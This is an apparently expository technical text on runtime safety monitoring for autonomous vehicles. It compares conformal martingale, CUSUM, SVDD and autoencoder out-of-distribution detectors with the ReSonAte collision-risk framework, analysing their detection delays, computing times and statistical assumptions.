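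In the simulations, a car travelling at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. One network estimates the distance from each camera image, and a second, trained by trial and error, controls the brakes. A new image arrives every 50 milliseconds. The distance network was trained on images with rain levels up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. The rain affects only the images, not the tyres' grip. In one run with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed. The monitors had to detect when the rain exceeded the range in the training data.

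### From a strange image to an alarm

The method starts with a nonconformity score, a number that is larger for images less like the training data. Several of the single-image scores used for vision-based landing would qualify. A raw score is hard to interpret, so Cai and Koutsoukos collected 2,040 further images under the training conditions, called the calibration set, and scored them in advance. The monitor ranks each new score against these:

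p = (number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / 2,040.

If 408 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, p is an unremarkable 0.2, but if only two do, p is about 0.001. These p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 as long as new images come from the same source as the calibration images. Ranking a new image takes almost no time because searching 2,040 sorted numbers needs only about 11 comparisons.

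A martingale then combines the p-values. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets, at fair odds, that the next p-value will be small. Each p-value multiplies the wealth by

ε p^(ε−1),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how boldly the gambler bets. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.81 multiplies the wealth by 0.56, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. The average multiplier over evenly spread p-values is exactly 1, so the gambler expects no profit while conditions stay normal. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row turn 1 into 125. Since nobody knows the best ε beforehand, Cai and Koutsoukos average the wealth over all values of ε. (Their formula can give p = 0, for which the bet pays an infinite amount, so a working program needs a small floor.)

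This construction is attractive because it can limit the chance of a false alarm however long the monitor runs. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so an alarm threshold of 100 would limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, which violates the assumption of independence. One odd but harmless object produces a run of small p-values, and Cai and Koutsoukos note that the wealth would keep growing even in familiar conditions. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, likewise restricts the guarantee to p-values that yield fair bets given everything seen so far. The braking monitors still use the martingale to add up evidence, but their thresholds were found by trial, so the 1/α guarantee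 doesn't apply to them.

### Two detectors for the same brake

*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) used martingales to find changes in a stream of data. According to Cai and Koutsoukos, the scores used in earlier work, such as distances to nearest neighbours, could not handle camera images in real time, so they replaced those scores with two kinds of neural network.

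The first is a variational autoencoder. It differs from the autoencoders described earlier in that its encoder produces a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. For each camera image, the monitor draws N codes at random, rebuilds an image from each, and uses the squared difference from the original as the score. This gives N p-values, and hence a martingale value M_t, for a single frame. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, then carries the evidence from frame to frame:

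S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_{t−1} − δ).

The constant δ pulls the sum down in ordinary conditions, and the monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold.

The other detector uses deep support vector data description (SVDD), a one-class method, which means that it learns from ordinary images only. Training teaches a network to map these images close to a fixed point. At run time, the squared distance from that point is the score. Each frame gives one score and one p-value, and the martingale covers the last N frames. The update is cheap because the wealth for a given ε depends only on the product of the p-values:

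ε^N × (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(ε−1).

When a new frame arrives, the monitor multiplies the product of the p-values in its window by the new p-value and divides it by the oldest one. This update takes the same time for a window of 5 frames as for one of 20.

Cai and Koutsoukos timed both detectors on a desktop computer with an RTX 2080 graphics card. They tested detection on 200 simulated approaches, 92 of which included rain above the training range. Both detectors caught all 92. For each N, the table gives the setting with the fewest false alarms.

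| Program | Median time (ms) | Longest time (ms) | False alarms in 108 ordinary runs | Average delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance network alone | 3.91 | 4.20 | – | – |
| Autoencoder, N = 5 | 18.71 | 18.81 | 0 | 19.84 |
| Autoencoder, N = 10 | 37.41 | 38.11 | 0 | 18.65 |
| Autoencoder, N = 20 | 75.22 | 78.83 | 0 | 18.46 |
| SVDD, N = 5 | 2.19 | 2.26 | 1 | 20.85 |
| SVDD, N = 10 | 2.19 | 2.29 | 0 | 17.78 |
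| SVDD, N = 20 | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0 | 13.29 |

Quadrupling the autoencoder's samples added 56 milliseconds of computation per frame and shortened the delay by 1.4 frames, or 0.07 seconds. Quadrupling the length of SVDD's window added almost no computation time and shortened the delay by more than a third. The autoencoder probably benefits less because its samples all come from one image. If that image contains something unusual, all N p-values tend to be small, so the extra samples add little information. In one ordinary run, the autoencoder's alarm signal rose because it could not reconstruct a speed-limit sign properly, while SVDD, which averages over real frames, reacted less.

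SVDD's delay of 13.29 frames is 0.66 seconds, during which a car moving at 27 metres per second travels about 18 metres. The rain increased gradually, and the delay was counted from the moment it passed 20, when the images were still very close to familiar ones, so a sudden cloudburst should be quicker to detect. Zero false alarms in 108 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7% per run (at 95% confidence), and each run lasted only seconds.

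### A detector slower than the camera

*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) extends the autoencoder to catch deliberate attacks. An attacker changes the camera image very slightly so that the network estimates that the stopped car is far away. The new autoencoder includes this distance estimate in its encoding of the image. When it receives an attacked image of a nearby car, it reconstructs an image of a distant one, and the large difference between the two images reveals the attack.

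Detection was excellent. In 100 ordinary and 100 attacked runs, the monitor missed nothing and raised no false alarms, with average delays of 1 to 9 frames depending on the settings. The timings are less encouraging:

| Program | Median time (ms) | Multiple of the braking network's time | Share of the 50 ms sampling period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking network | 3.93 | 1 | 8% |
| Detector, N = 5 | 18.99 | 4.8 | 38% |
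| Detector, N = 10 | 37.99 | 9.7 | 76% |
| Detector, N = 20 | 76.52 | 19.5 | 153% |

Each sample takes about 3.8 milliseconds, nearly as long as the braking network itself. With N = 20, the detector overruns the 50-millisecond sampling period by 26.5 milliseconds, and even its fastest run took 76.32 milliseconds. If it processed every image, it would be more than half a second behind after one second of driving. Skipping every other image would halve the rate at which it collects evidence. The published delays are measured in frames, so they reflect neither the backlog nor the slower collection of evidence. About 13 samples would fit into the period, or 12 if the braking network had to run in the same 50 milliseconds.

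Cai and colleagues nevertheless write that the execution times are "much smaller than the sampling time" and that the method therefore suits real-time detection. This is untrue for N = 20 and overstated for N = 10, which leaves 12 milliseconds for everything else on a desktop graphics card. The first paper makes a similar claim, which holds for SVDD. The execution time for N = 20 also fits within the 100-millisecond period of that paper's second test system, but not within the emergency brake's 50-millisecond period.

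The overrun at N = 20 matters little in practice, because the quickest detection in the follow-up study, a delay of one frame, came with N = 5. Better programming might also remove much of the computing time. The times are almost exactly proportional to N, which suggests that the program ran the encoder again for every sample even though the encoder's output doesn't change. The SVDD network has nearly the same layers as the first study's encoder and takes about 2.2 milliseconds, so encoding once and decoding 20 times might take about 33 milliseconds. A graphics card could also decode several samples at once.

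### What fewer false alarms cost in delay

Every monitor that accumulates evidence has a threshold, and raising it makes false alarms rarer and true alarms later. The exchange rate is surprisingly favourable. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply the classical theory to networks that predict where nearby vehicles will go. Their CUSUM adds up, for each prediction error, the logarithm of how much likelier that error is after a change than before it. When false alarms are rare, the delay is approximately

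delay ≈ log(average number of frames between false alarms) / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence that one frame supplies after the change.

For one network and dataset, Guo and colleagues measured D as 0.2026. If errors arrive 10 times per second, allowing one false alarm per 10,000 frames, or every 17 minutes, gives a delay of about 45 frames, or 4.5 seconds. Allowing only one per 1,000 hours gives a delay of about 86 frames, or 8.6 seconds. Making false alarms 3,600 times rarer therefore less than doubles the delay. Both delays are too long for an emergency, and raising the threshold would lengthen them. Doubling D would halve both delays, so a more informative score justifies a good deal of extra computation.

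The original martingale does much worse than this formula. At ε = 0.5, the gambler's wealth typically shrinks by about 18% per frame in normal conditions, because many small losses outweigh the occasional win. After 1,000 normal frames, it would take about 120 consecutive p-values of 0.01 to bring the wealth back to 1. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the delay can grow in proportion to how long the system ran normally before the change. At the latest change simulated in the paper, the original martingale took roughly 350 times as long to raise an alarm as the paper's method.

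Their remedy is to start a new gambler at every frame and add up all the wealth, so that one gambler always starts just before the shift. For a fixed betting rule, the monitor only has to store the total. At each frame it adds the new gambler's stake and multiplies the sum by the new bet. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no detector can do better in the long run. The braking monitors avoid most of the problem in cruder ways, SVDD by dropping old frames and the autoencoder by never letting its sum fall below zero. The proofs assume independent observations, so they do not transfer directly to video.

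A limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm suits a single landing better than a car that drives for years, for which an average time between false alarms is more natural. False alarms can still come early when the average is long, so the detectors of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also satisfy a stricter condition. If the average is set to at least 10,000 frames, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 is at most 1%.

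For tasks of known length, a designer can change the threshold over time. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) limits the chance of a false alarm by step t to α a^−(K−t), where K is the task length and a is at least 1. With α = 5%, K = 200 and a = 1.01, the limit is 1.8% halfway through and rises to 5% at the end. This makes needless early interruptions rarer, but the monitor needs stronger evidence to report a problem that starts early.

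Many engineers use a simpler rule and wait for several warnings in a row. *EvoEye* (2026), a driving monitor that takes 6.26 milliseconds per check on a CPU and 10.6 on a GPU, generally detected fewer unsafe runs as the required number of consecutive warnings rose. With three in a row and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 82.6% of unsafe runs in one driving scenario and 33.3% in another. Under this rule, a single frame without a warning resets the count to zero, while the same frame would lower a cumulative sum only slightly.

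### DC-MMD: watching the errors of traffic prediction

The formula for delay assumes that ordinary errors follow one fixed pattern, but in traffic they do not. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, March 2026) proposes a monitor called DC-MMD (data-driven cumulative maximum mean discrepancy) that allows for normal changes in how difficult traffic is to predict. It measures only the distance between a neighbouring vehicle's actual position and the position the network predicted.

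Guo and Su describe normal errors with a two-state hidden Markov model. Traffic is easy to predict in the low-error state, while the high-error state reflects dense traffic, blocked views or sudden manoeuvres. Errors stay low for long periods on motorways but often switch between low and high on crowded city streets. A run of large errors can therefore occur in familiar conditions.

The model adds almost no computation at run time because the monitor compares pairs of consecutive errors rather than estimating which state the traffic is in. Suppose one drive alternates between small and large errors, and another has ten small errors followed by ten large ones. Both drives have the same distribution of individual errors but different distributions of pairs. Comparing pairs can therefore detect a change in how errors switch between small and large, as well as a change in their size.

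The monitor collects m = 50 errors, about 5 seconds at 10 per second, and compares their pairs with pairs from the training data. Its measure of distance between the two groups, X and Y, is

D² = average k(X, X′) + average k(Y, Y′) − 2 × average k(X, Y).

The kernel k is close to 1 for similar pairs and close to 0 for very different ones. If the groups match, pairs resemble each other as much across groups as within them, and D is near zero. The monitor then updates a cumulative sum once per block,

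W = max(0, W + D − ζ),

and raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. It needs no description of what a dangerous change would look like. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models*, supplied the underlying theory. The limit on the delay grows in proportion to b, while the guaranteed average time between false alarms grows exponentially with b, so the delay is again logarithmic.

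For this to work, the offset ζ has to exceed the average value of D in normal traffic. Guo and Su set ζ to 0.05, the average distance they measured on ordinary blocks. At that value, the sum does not tend to fall in normal traffic, so the exponential guarantee would need a somewhat larger ζ.

Guo and Su give the computational cost as O(1), or constant, per step. This means that it does not grow with the length of the drive or the size of the prediction network. It does grow with the block length. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a block at O(m²), which averages O(m) per step. With 50 errors per block and a reference group of the same size, the monitor evaluates the kernel about 3,600 times per block, or 72 times per step on average, though all the work falls at the end of the block. The timing table assigns methods to broad classes and gives no measured times:

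| Monitor | Growth per step | Time class | AUROC, motorway | AUROC, dense city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of each error alone | O(1) | Below 0.01 ms | 71% | 58% |
| Classical CUSUM | O(1) | Below 0.01 ms | 82% | 69% |
| DC-MMD | O(1) | Below 0.01 ms | 93% | 84% |
| Ensemble of N networks | O(N) | Above 10 ms | – | – |

Guo and Su (2025) measured a related monitor in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*. A CUSUM took 4.3 milliseconds, and Mode-Aware CUSUM, which guesses the current error state and adjusts its threshold, took 5.1. An ensemble took 38.7 milliseconds and Monte Carlo dropout took 29.4. The CUSUM times apparently include a forward pass of the prediction network, which would explain why they are hundreds of times larger than the figure for the class in the later table.

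Mode-Aware CUSUM was also the strongest sequential rival to DC-MMD in the 2026 tests. At equal false-alarm rates, DC-MMD's detection delay was roughly 15% to 35% shorter across three sets of recorded traffic. The shifts were artificial. Recorded vehicle paths were moved by about half a metre on average, which raised the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. When the errors contained more extreme values than expected, DC-MMD's delay rose by 17% to 18% and classical CUSUM's by 38% to 52%.

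The absolute delays are hard to interpret because their units are unclear. In one comparison, Guo and Su report delays of 17.5 for DC-MMD and 26.9 for Mode-Aware CUSUM, at a mean time to false alarm of "about 2". The 2025 paper reports this time as a power of ten, so the 2 probably means 100 steps, or one false alarm every 10 seconds, which is too frequent for any driver to accept. If the delays are in steps, 17.5 is too short for a monitor that decides once every 50 steps, since the next decision would come about 25 steps after a change on average. The experiments may have used overlapping windows, which the timing table mentions but the algorithm does not. If the delays are in blocks, 17.5 means almost a minute and a half.

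DC-MMD also had no advantage over one simpler method. When the monitors had no advance information about what the change would look like, a CUSUM designed for that situation had a delay of 16.4, compared with 16.7 for DC-MMD. This CUSUM assumes only that errors grow by at least some minimum amount, so a team that expects errors simply to get larger could use it instead.

### Computing time and waiting time

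Neither the time class nor the delay in steps includes the wait for the prediction errors. A prediction's average error is known only after the whole predicted period has passed. In the 2024 study by Guo and colleagues, predictions on motorway data covered 25 frames, or 2.5 seconds at 10 frames per second. Checking only the first few predicted positions would shorten the wait, but short predictions are easier and their errors probably reveal less.

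*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares three free software tools and separates the two kinds of time. Its networks classified aerial photographs, as a drone might. When the photographs came from a different collection, the smallest network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Sample-level methods judged each photograph separately, and window-level methods tested whether a group of 16, 32 or 64 photographs differed as a whole from the training data.

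The sample-level methods were fast but detected shifts poorly. The fastest took 0.146 milliseconds per image and had an AUROC of 72.6%. A Mahalanobis distance reached only 77.3% and took 3.7 milliseconds, 25 times as long. At a threshold that caught 95% of the shifted images, every one of these methods would also have flagged more than 80% of the ordinary ones. Window-level tests generally detected more shifts as the window grew, and one was already reliable with 16 images. But the main results cover only shifted windows, so they do not show how often these tests would raise false alarms.

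Almansour and Tonguz timed the window-level tests from the moment the window was full. They excluded the time it takes to fill the window because that depends on the camera, but it may be the larger part of the delay for the vehicle. At 20 images per second, 16 images take 0.8 seconds to arrive and 64 take 3.2 seconds. If windows do not overlap, a shift that begins partway through one may go unnoticed until the next is full. The same statistical test ran at different speeds in two of the tools, so the computing time depended partly on the software.

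Martingales and cumulative sums are a compromise between the two, because they score each image as it arrives, with no fixed waiting time. Strong evidence triggers an alarm within a frame or two, as it did for the attacked images, and weak evidence takes longer. SVDD takes about 2 milliseconds per frame, which makes it the better of the two braking detectors in almost every respect.

### Shifts that do no harm

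All these monitors detect change, which is not always dangerous. Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their detectors on a network that steers a simulated car, with black lines painted on the road to mislead it. The detectors flagged the lines in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, an emergency stop would have been unnecessary, at least in hindsight.

Monitors can also miss harmful shifts. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) simulated changes in how often each class of object appeared. Even when the martingales started on normal data, only a small fraction of them detected a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10%. If the shift was present from the start, they did not grow at all, because they compared new data only with earlier data from the same stream. A fixed calibration set, like the one in the braking study,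 avoids this last problem.

DC-MMD comes closer to measuring harm because it monitors the network's errors rather than its inputs. But not every error endangers the car, so some systems feed the detector's output into a separate risk calculation.

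## ReSonAte: a simulated car that calculates its collision risk

*ReSonAte* (2021) describes a framework that uses the outputs of several monitors, the weather and any known faults to calculate the expected number of collisions per minute. Its main example is a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. A neural network drives the car using three forward-facing cameras, and an emergency brake overrides the network if radar detects an obstacle closer than the safe braking distance.

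### From a threat to a collision

The calculation follows a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers use to show how a hazard can lead to an accident. The threats are on the left, here a pedestrian crossing the road and a vehicle in the car's path. The top event is in the middle and marks the point at which control is being lost, here when the car is approaching an obstruction at an unsafe speed. The consequence, a collision, is on the right. Barriers are on the lines between these events. The trained controller is the barrier between each threat and the top event, because it should slow the car in time. The emergency brake is the barrier between the top event and the collision.

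Every threat has a rate, in occurrences per minute, and every barrier has a probability of working. Both can depend on the current state, meaning the faults, weather and monitor outputs at that moment. If barriers b_1 to b_n lie between events e_1 and e_2, then

R(e_2) = R(e_1) × (1 − P(b_1)) × … × (1 − P(b_n)),

where R is an event's rate and P(b) is the probability that barrier b works. Where several threats lead to the top event, their contributions add up.

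Suppose pedestrians cross in front of the car 0.5 times per minute and the controller fails to slow down for 10% of them. Vehicles block its path once per minute, and it fails to slow down for 20% of those. The top event then occurs 0.5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.25 times per minute. In ReSonAte, the emergency brake succeeds with probability 0.833 in dry weather or light rain, so the collision rate is 0.25 × 0.167 = 0.042 per minute, or one collision every 24 minutes. In the heaviest rain, the brake succeeds with probability only 0.056. With everything else unchanged, the collision rate rises to 0.25 × 0.944 = 0.236 per minute, or about one every four minutes. If R is the collision rate, the probability of at least one collision within t minutes is 1 − e^(−Rt). For one minute, this is 4% in light rain and 21% in the heaviest rain.

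ReSonAte's risk calculation takes three multiplications, an addition and a few table lookups. It took 0.3 milliseconds on average, and most of that was probably program overhead. The time should grow only in proportion to the number of threats and barriers, because the framework allows lines to branch or join only at the top event. The 0.3 milliseconds does not include the time needed to run the monitors that supply the inputs.

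### The monitors behind the numbers

*Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, describes these monitors in detail. Each of the three cameras has a blur detector and an occlusion detector, which gives six yes-or-no outputs. The blur detector compares every pixel with its neighbours. Sharp edges produce large differences, so if the differences vary too little across the image, the detector reports blur. The occlusion detector reports a fault if connected black pixels cover more than 10% of the image. Neither detector uses a neural network. Each needs a few operations per pixel, so an image of 640 by 480 pixels takes a few million operations, which an ordinary processor can complete in milliseconds.

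The seventh input needs far more computation. It comes from an autoencoder that detects unfamiliar scenes and accumulates evidence in a martingale, much like the one on the emergency-braking car. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) provides the closest measurements, from several detectors timed on a single processor core. An autoencoder that reconstructed whole images took 53 milliseconds per image and used 3.6 gigabytes of memory. A version that examined five of the 30 variables in the autoencoder's internal code took 74 milliseconds and used 2.49 gigabytes. That simulated car received an image every 77 milliseconds, so this second detector alone would take up nearly all of one core's time.

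The autoencoder takes 53 milliseconds, about 180 times as long as the risk arithmetic. This ratio is rough because the timed network had more filters per layer than the one Ramakrishna and colleagues used, and a graphics card would be faster. Still, the autoencoder accounts for almost all of the time needed to produce a risk estimate. At design time, choosing the autoencoder's settings took 837 minutes with a guided search and 10,925 minutes, more than a week, with an exhaustive one. Both searches found the same settings.

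### Twelve table entries instead of 64

The controller's chance of handling a threat depends on all seven inputs. A table with a cell for every combination of the six camera faults would have 2^6 = 64 cells, and a fourth camera with the same two detectors would raise that to 256. Adding the autoencoder's output to the table, divided into ten ranges, would multiply either number by ten.

ReSonAte instead has a separate two-entry table for each fault, 12 entries in total, and a smooth curve for the autoencoder. For example, the controller's success probability is 0.443 when the right-hand camera is sharp and 0.270 when it is blurred. The framework combines the seven pieces as

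P(b | s) = P(b | m) × [P(b | d_1) / P(b)] × … × [P(b | d_6) / P(b)],

where s is the full state, m is the autoencoder's output, d_1 to d_6 are the camera faults, and P(b) is the controller's overall success rate, 0.4. A blurred right-hand camera thus contributes a factor of 0.270 / 0.4 = 0.68, and a sharp one a factor of 0.443 / 0.4 = 1.11, whatever the other cameras are doing. With the curve that Ramakrishna and colleagues published, and leaving out a constant factor for the sensors, the controller handles 72% of threats when no camera is faulty and the autoencoder's output is zero. This falls to 42% when the output reaches its alarm threshold of 20.

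The separate tables reduce the amount of simulation needed. They save hardly any time at run time, because looking up one cell out of 64 is as quick as looking up one out of two. ReSonAte used 300 simulated scenarios to estimate one barrier. Spread over 64 cells, these would average fewer than five per cell, and the combinations with many simultaneous faults might have none. With six separate tables, every scenario contributes to each table.

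ReSonAte estimates each entry using Laplace's rule of succession. If a barrier faces n threats and fails k times, its estimated success probability is 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2). This prevents a barrier from being rated perfect after a few successes, but the estimate doesn't show how many threats it is based on. For example, the emergency brake's 0.833 in light rain could come from four threats with no failures or ten threats with one.

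The calculation grows further when the state is uncertain, because it must cover every possible state and weight each result by that state's probability. Six camera faults, a possible radar failure and five levels of rain make 2^7 × 5 = 640 states. If each took the full 0.3 milliseconds, one estimate would take 192 milliseconds. ReSonAte avoids this at run time by treating the weather as known and the monitors' outputs as given. The landing aircraft in the next case needs an exact calculation over states it cannot observe.

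### Comparing the estimates with actual collisions

The team tested the estimates in 600 simulated runs across 46 scenes with randomly chosen weather. The estimated collision rates broadly tracked the actual collisions, so the framework could distinguish dangerous conditions from safer ones in this simulator.

The evidence is weaker for the estimates in individual scenes. Each scene had about 13 runs. If a car crashes in 30% of runs, the standard error over 13 runs is about 13 percentage points, so the comparison could hardly distinguish a true rate of 20% from one of 40%. A few of the 46 scenes had also supplied data for the tables, so the test was not fully independent. This prototype also collided fairly often, which made collisions easy to count. The test does not show how accurate the estimates would be for a car that rarely crashes.

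### Simulating failures that almost never happen

A good barrier rarely fails, and this makes it expensive to test. Suppose that it fails with probability p each time a threat occurs. The chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, engineers need so many failure-free runs that a barrier failing at rate p would have at most a 5% chance of producing them:

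(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, n must be at least about 3/p.

Even if the barrier never failed, 300 runs would only show that its failure probability is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs, and showing that it is below one in a million would take 3 million. Ramakrishna and colleagues took 323 minutes to simulate 250 random scenes on a desktop computer with four graphics cards, or about 1.3 minutes per scene. At that speed, 30,000 runs would take 27 days and 3 million would take more than seven years. A single failure would increase the number of runs required.

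Ramakrishna and colleagues developed two samplers to steer simulation towards dangerous scenes. Random neighbourhood search picks scenes at random until one exceeds a risk threshold, then tries similar scenes, for instance with slightly more rain or a slightly lower sun. Once it has tried enough similar scenes, it moves to a different part of the search space. Guided Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all earlier results, then picks the scene with the highest sum of predicted risk and a bonus for uncertainty. Fitting that model takes time proportional to the cube of the number of scenes, so doubling the scenes makes fitting take eight times as long.

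They compared the new samplers with random search, a fixed grid, and a Halton sequence, which spreads its points evenly over the possible scenes. Each sampler produced 250 scenes. The last column of the table is the share of high-risk scenes multiplied by the number of scenes each sampler completed in a separate 60-minute test.

| Sampler | High-risk scenes | Time for 250 scenes (minutes) | High-risk scenes per hour |
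|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 56% | 309 | 27 |
| Random | 66% | 323 | 31 |
| Halton sequence | 71% | 315 | 36 |
| Random neighbourhood search | 83% | 332 | 38 |
| Guided Bayesian optimisation | 92% | 897 | 17 |

Guided Bayesian optimisation has the highest success rate per scene but finds the fewest high-risk scenes per hour. It would be worth using only if each simulation took much longer than 1.3 minutes, because choosing the next scene would then be a small part of the total time. Random neighbourhood search does only slightly better than the Halton sequence, which doesn't use earlier results. But the new samplers produced more varied groups of dangerous scenes, which also matters when engineers look for weaknesses.

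Random search found high-risk scenes two-thirds of the time in this test, so the results don't show how well the samplers would find a failure that occurs once in a million scenes. The risk score combined ReSonAte's own estimate with traffic violations such as running a red light. A search guided by this score therefore tends to find dangers that the estimator already recognises. Violations were uncommon even in high-risk scenes, which Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute to a well-trained controller and an effective emergency brake.

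Guided sampling can also bias the estimated failure rate. If storms make up 1% of real driving but half the simulated scenes, the raw failure rate will be far too high. Engineers can correct this by giving each storm scene a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, but they need to know how often the sampler would select each kind of scene, which is difficult when the selection depends on earlier results. ReSonAte's tables partly avoid this bias, because extra storms do not distort an entry that applies only to storms. They can still distort other entries, such as those for camera blur, if blur and storms often occur together.

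After Ramakrishna and colleagues retrained the controller with 50 of the dangerous scenes, it committed violations in 6 of 80 test scenes, down from 11. Both the original and retrained controllers ran red lights.

### When barriers fail together

Assuming that barriers fail independently keeps the number of simulations manageable. Suppose engineers want to show that two barriers each fail at most once in 100 threats. This takes 300 failure-free runs per barrier, or 600 in total. If the barriers fail independently, both fail together at most once in 10,000 threats. Showing that directly would take 30,000 failure-free runs, which is 29,400 more.

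ReSonAte's estimate can also be badly wrong, because it assumes that no two barriers share a failure mode. The trained controller and the emergency brake both stop the car with the same brakes and tyres. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause such as worn brakes, both fail about once in 1,000 threats, and the true risk is about 11 times the estimate. Including the shared cause in the state would solve this, because the tables could give both barriers a lower success probability when the brakes were worn, but somebody would have to think of the cause, find a way to measure it, and simulate it.

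*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a similar warning about simplified risk calculations in which several probabilities depend on a common variable. ReSonAte's treatment of uncertain states is an example, because it averages the probabilities for barriers before the top event separately from those for barriers after it. Suppose calm and stormy weather are equally likely. The controller fails for 10% of threats in calm weather and 50% in storms, and the emergency brake fails 10% of the time in calm weather and 90% in storms. The average failure rates are 30% and 50%, and multiplying them gives a 15% chance that both fail. The correct figure is 23%, the average of 0.1 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.9. Separate averaging gives too low a figure because it ignores that both barriers are weaker in storms. The error disappears when the car knows the weather, because no averaging is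 needed.

The assumption about camera faults can push the estimate the other way. Rain may blur all three cameras at once, and ReSonAte then reduces the controller's success probability three times for a single cause, to 47% of its value with three sharp cameras. The formula can also produce a probability above 100%. If the success rate was 90% under each of two conditions and 40% overall, the combined result would be 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.4, or about 200%. The effects in the published camera tables are too small to cause this by themselves, but a team that reused the method with stronger effects could get an invalid probability.

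### Newer risk indicators for road vehicles

Bayesian networks are a more flexible alternative to the bow tie. They use arrows to link each variable to those it directly influences, so rain can affect a camera, a detector and a brake within one model. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) builds such a network from a hazard analysis of automated valet parking. As the environment changes, the network updates the object detector's expected performance and the variance around it, whereas ReSonAte gives a single rate.

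Modelling the dependence brings back the large tables that ReSonAte avoided. In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no variable with six yes-or-no influences needs a table of 64 rows unless the designers simplify it. *RESPOND* (2025), a paper on a driving system that uses a language model, notes that probabilistic graphical models scale poorly to real-time traffic with many road users, especially when planning uses a fine grid of positions and times.

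Crash data is scarce, so some newer methods learn from ordinary driving instead. In *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026) train a model on everyday traffic without collision labels. The model learns how much space road users normally keep in a given context, then uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to estimate the risk when the gap becomes unusually small. This greatly reduces the need to simulate accidents, but the crash risk is extrapolated from normal behaviour, so its accuracy depends on how well near misses resemble collisions.

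Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, keep a learned estimate close to a physical formula. They start with the time a vehicle needs to react and brake. With a reaction time of 1 second, a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a braking deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 3 seconds, plus a small allowance for uncertainty. A neural network can adjust the typical value for the situation, but only by a factor of two in either direction, so even a badly wrong network cannot reduce 3 seconds to almost nothing. A later correction is looser and can multiply or divide the odds of danger by up to 7.4, which could turn a risk of 10% into 45% or 1.5%.

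Their method still relies on multiplication to combine the road users. If R_j is the risk from road user j, the total is

R = 1 − (1 − R_1) × (1 − R_2) × … × (1 − R_J).

The total risk grows with the number of road users. Ten with a 5% risk each give a total of 40%, and twenty give 64%. Two pedestrians walking together count as two dangers, even though a car that stops for one will usually stop for both. Luo and colleagues therefore compare only drives with the same surrounding road users. The neural network processes each road user in turn, so its computation grows with their number too. The method uses the paths that everyone took, so it can only score a drive afterwards and cannot serve as a runtime safety monitor in its present form.

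Learned risk models that do run during driving can be very fast. *MotoSafety* (2026) estimates collision risk for motorcycles and other two-wheelers from a sequence of motion data. The model takes up 4.38 megabytes and needs 0.135 milliseconds per sample on an ordinary processor. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The time per sample is an average over batches of 32, so a full batch takes about 4.3 milliseconds. A motorcycle receives one sample at a time, and its latency would probably lie between the two figures. Accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 93.9% when the model used 21 input features instead of 64, which would allow a cheaper set of sensors. All tests used data from a riding simulator.

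Learning can improve on formulas because the same measurement can mean different things. *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems* (Patel, 2024) gives the example of a car that brakes without reason. Braking increases the time until the car would hit the vehicle ahead, which looks safer, but it also increases the danger of being hit from behind. Patel simulated such faults and trained models to predict how severe and how controllable a situation was, using features computed from sensor data every 0.1 seconds. These features, such as the deceleration needed to avoid a crash, take only a few arithmetic operations once the positions and speeds of other vehicles are known.

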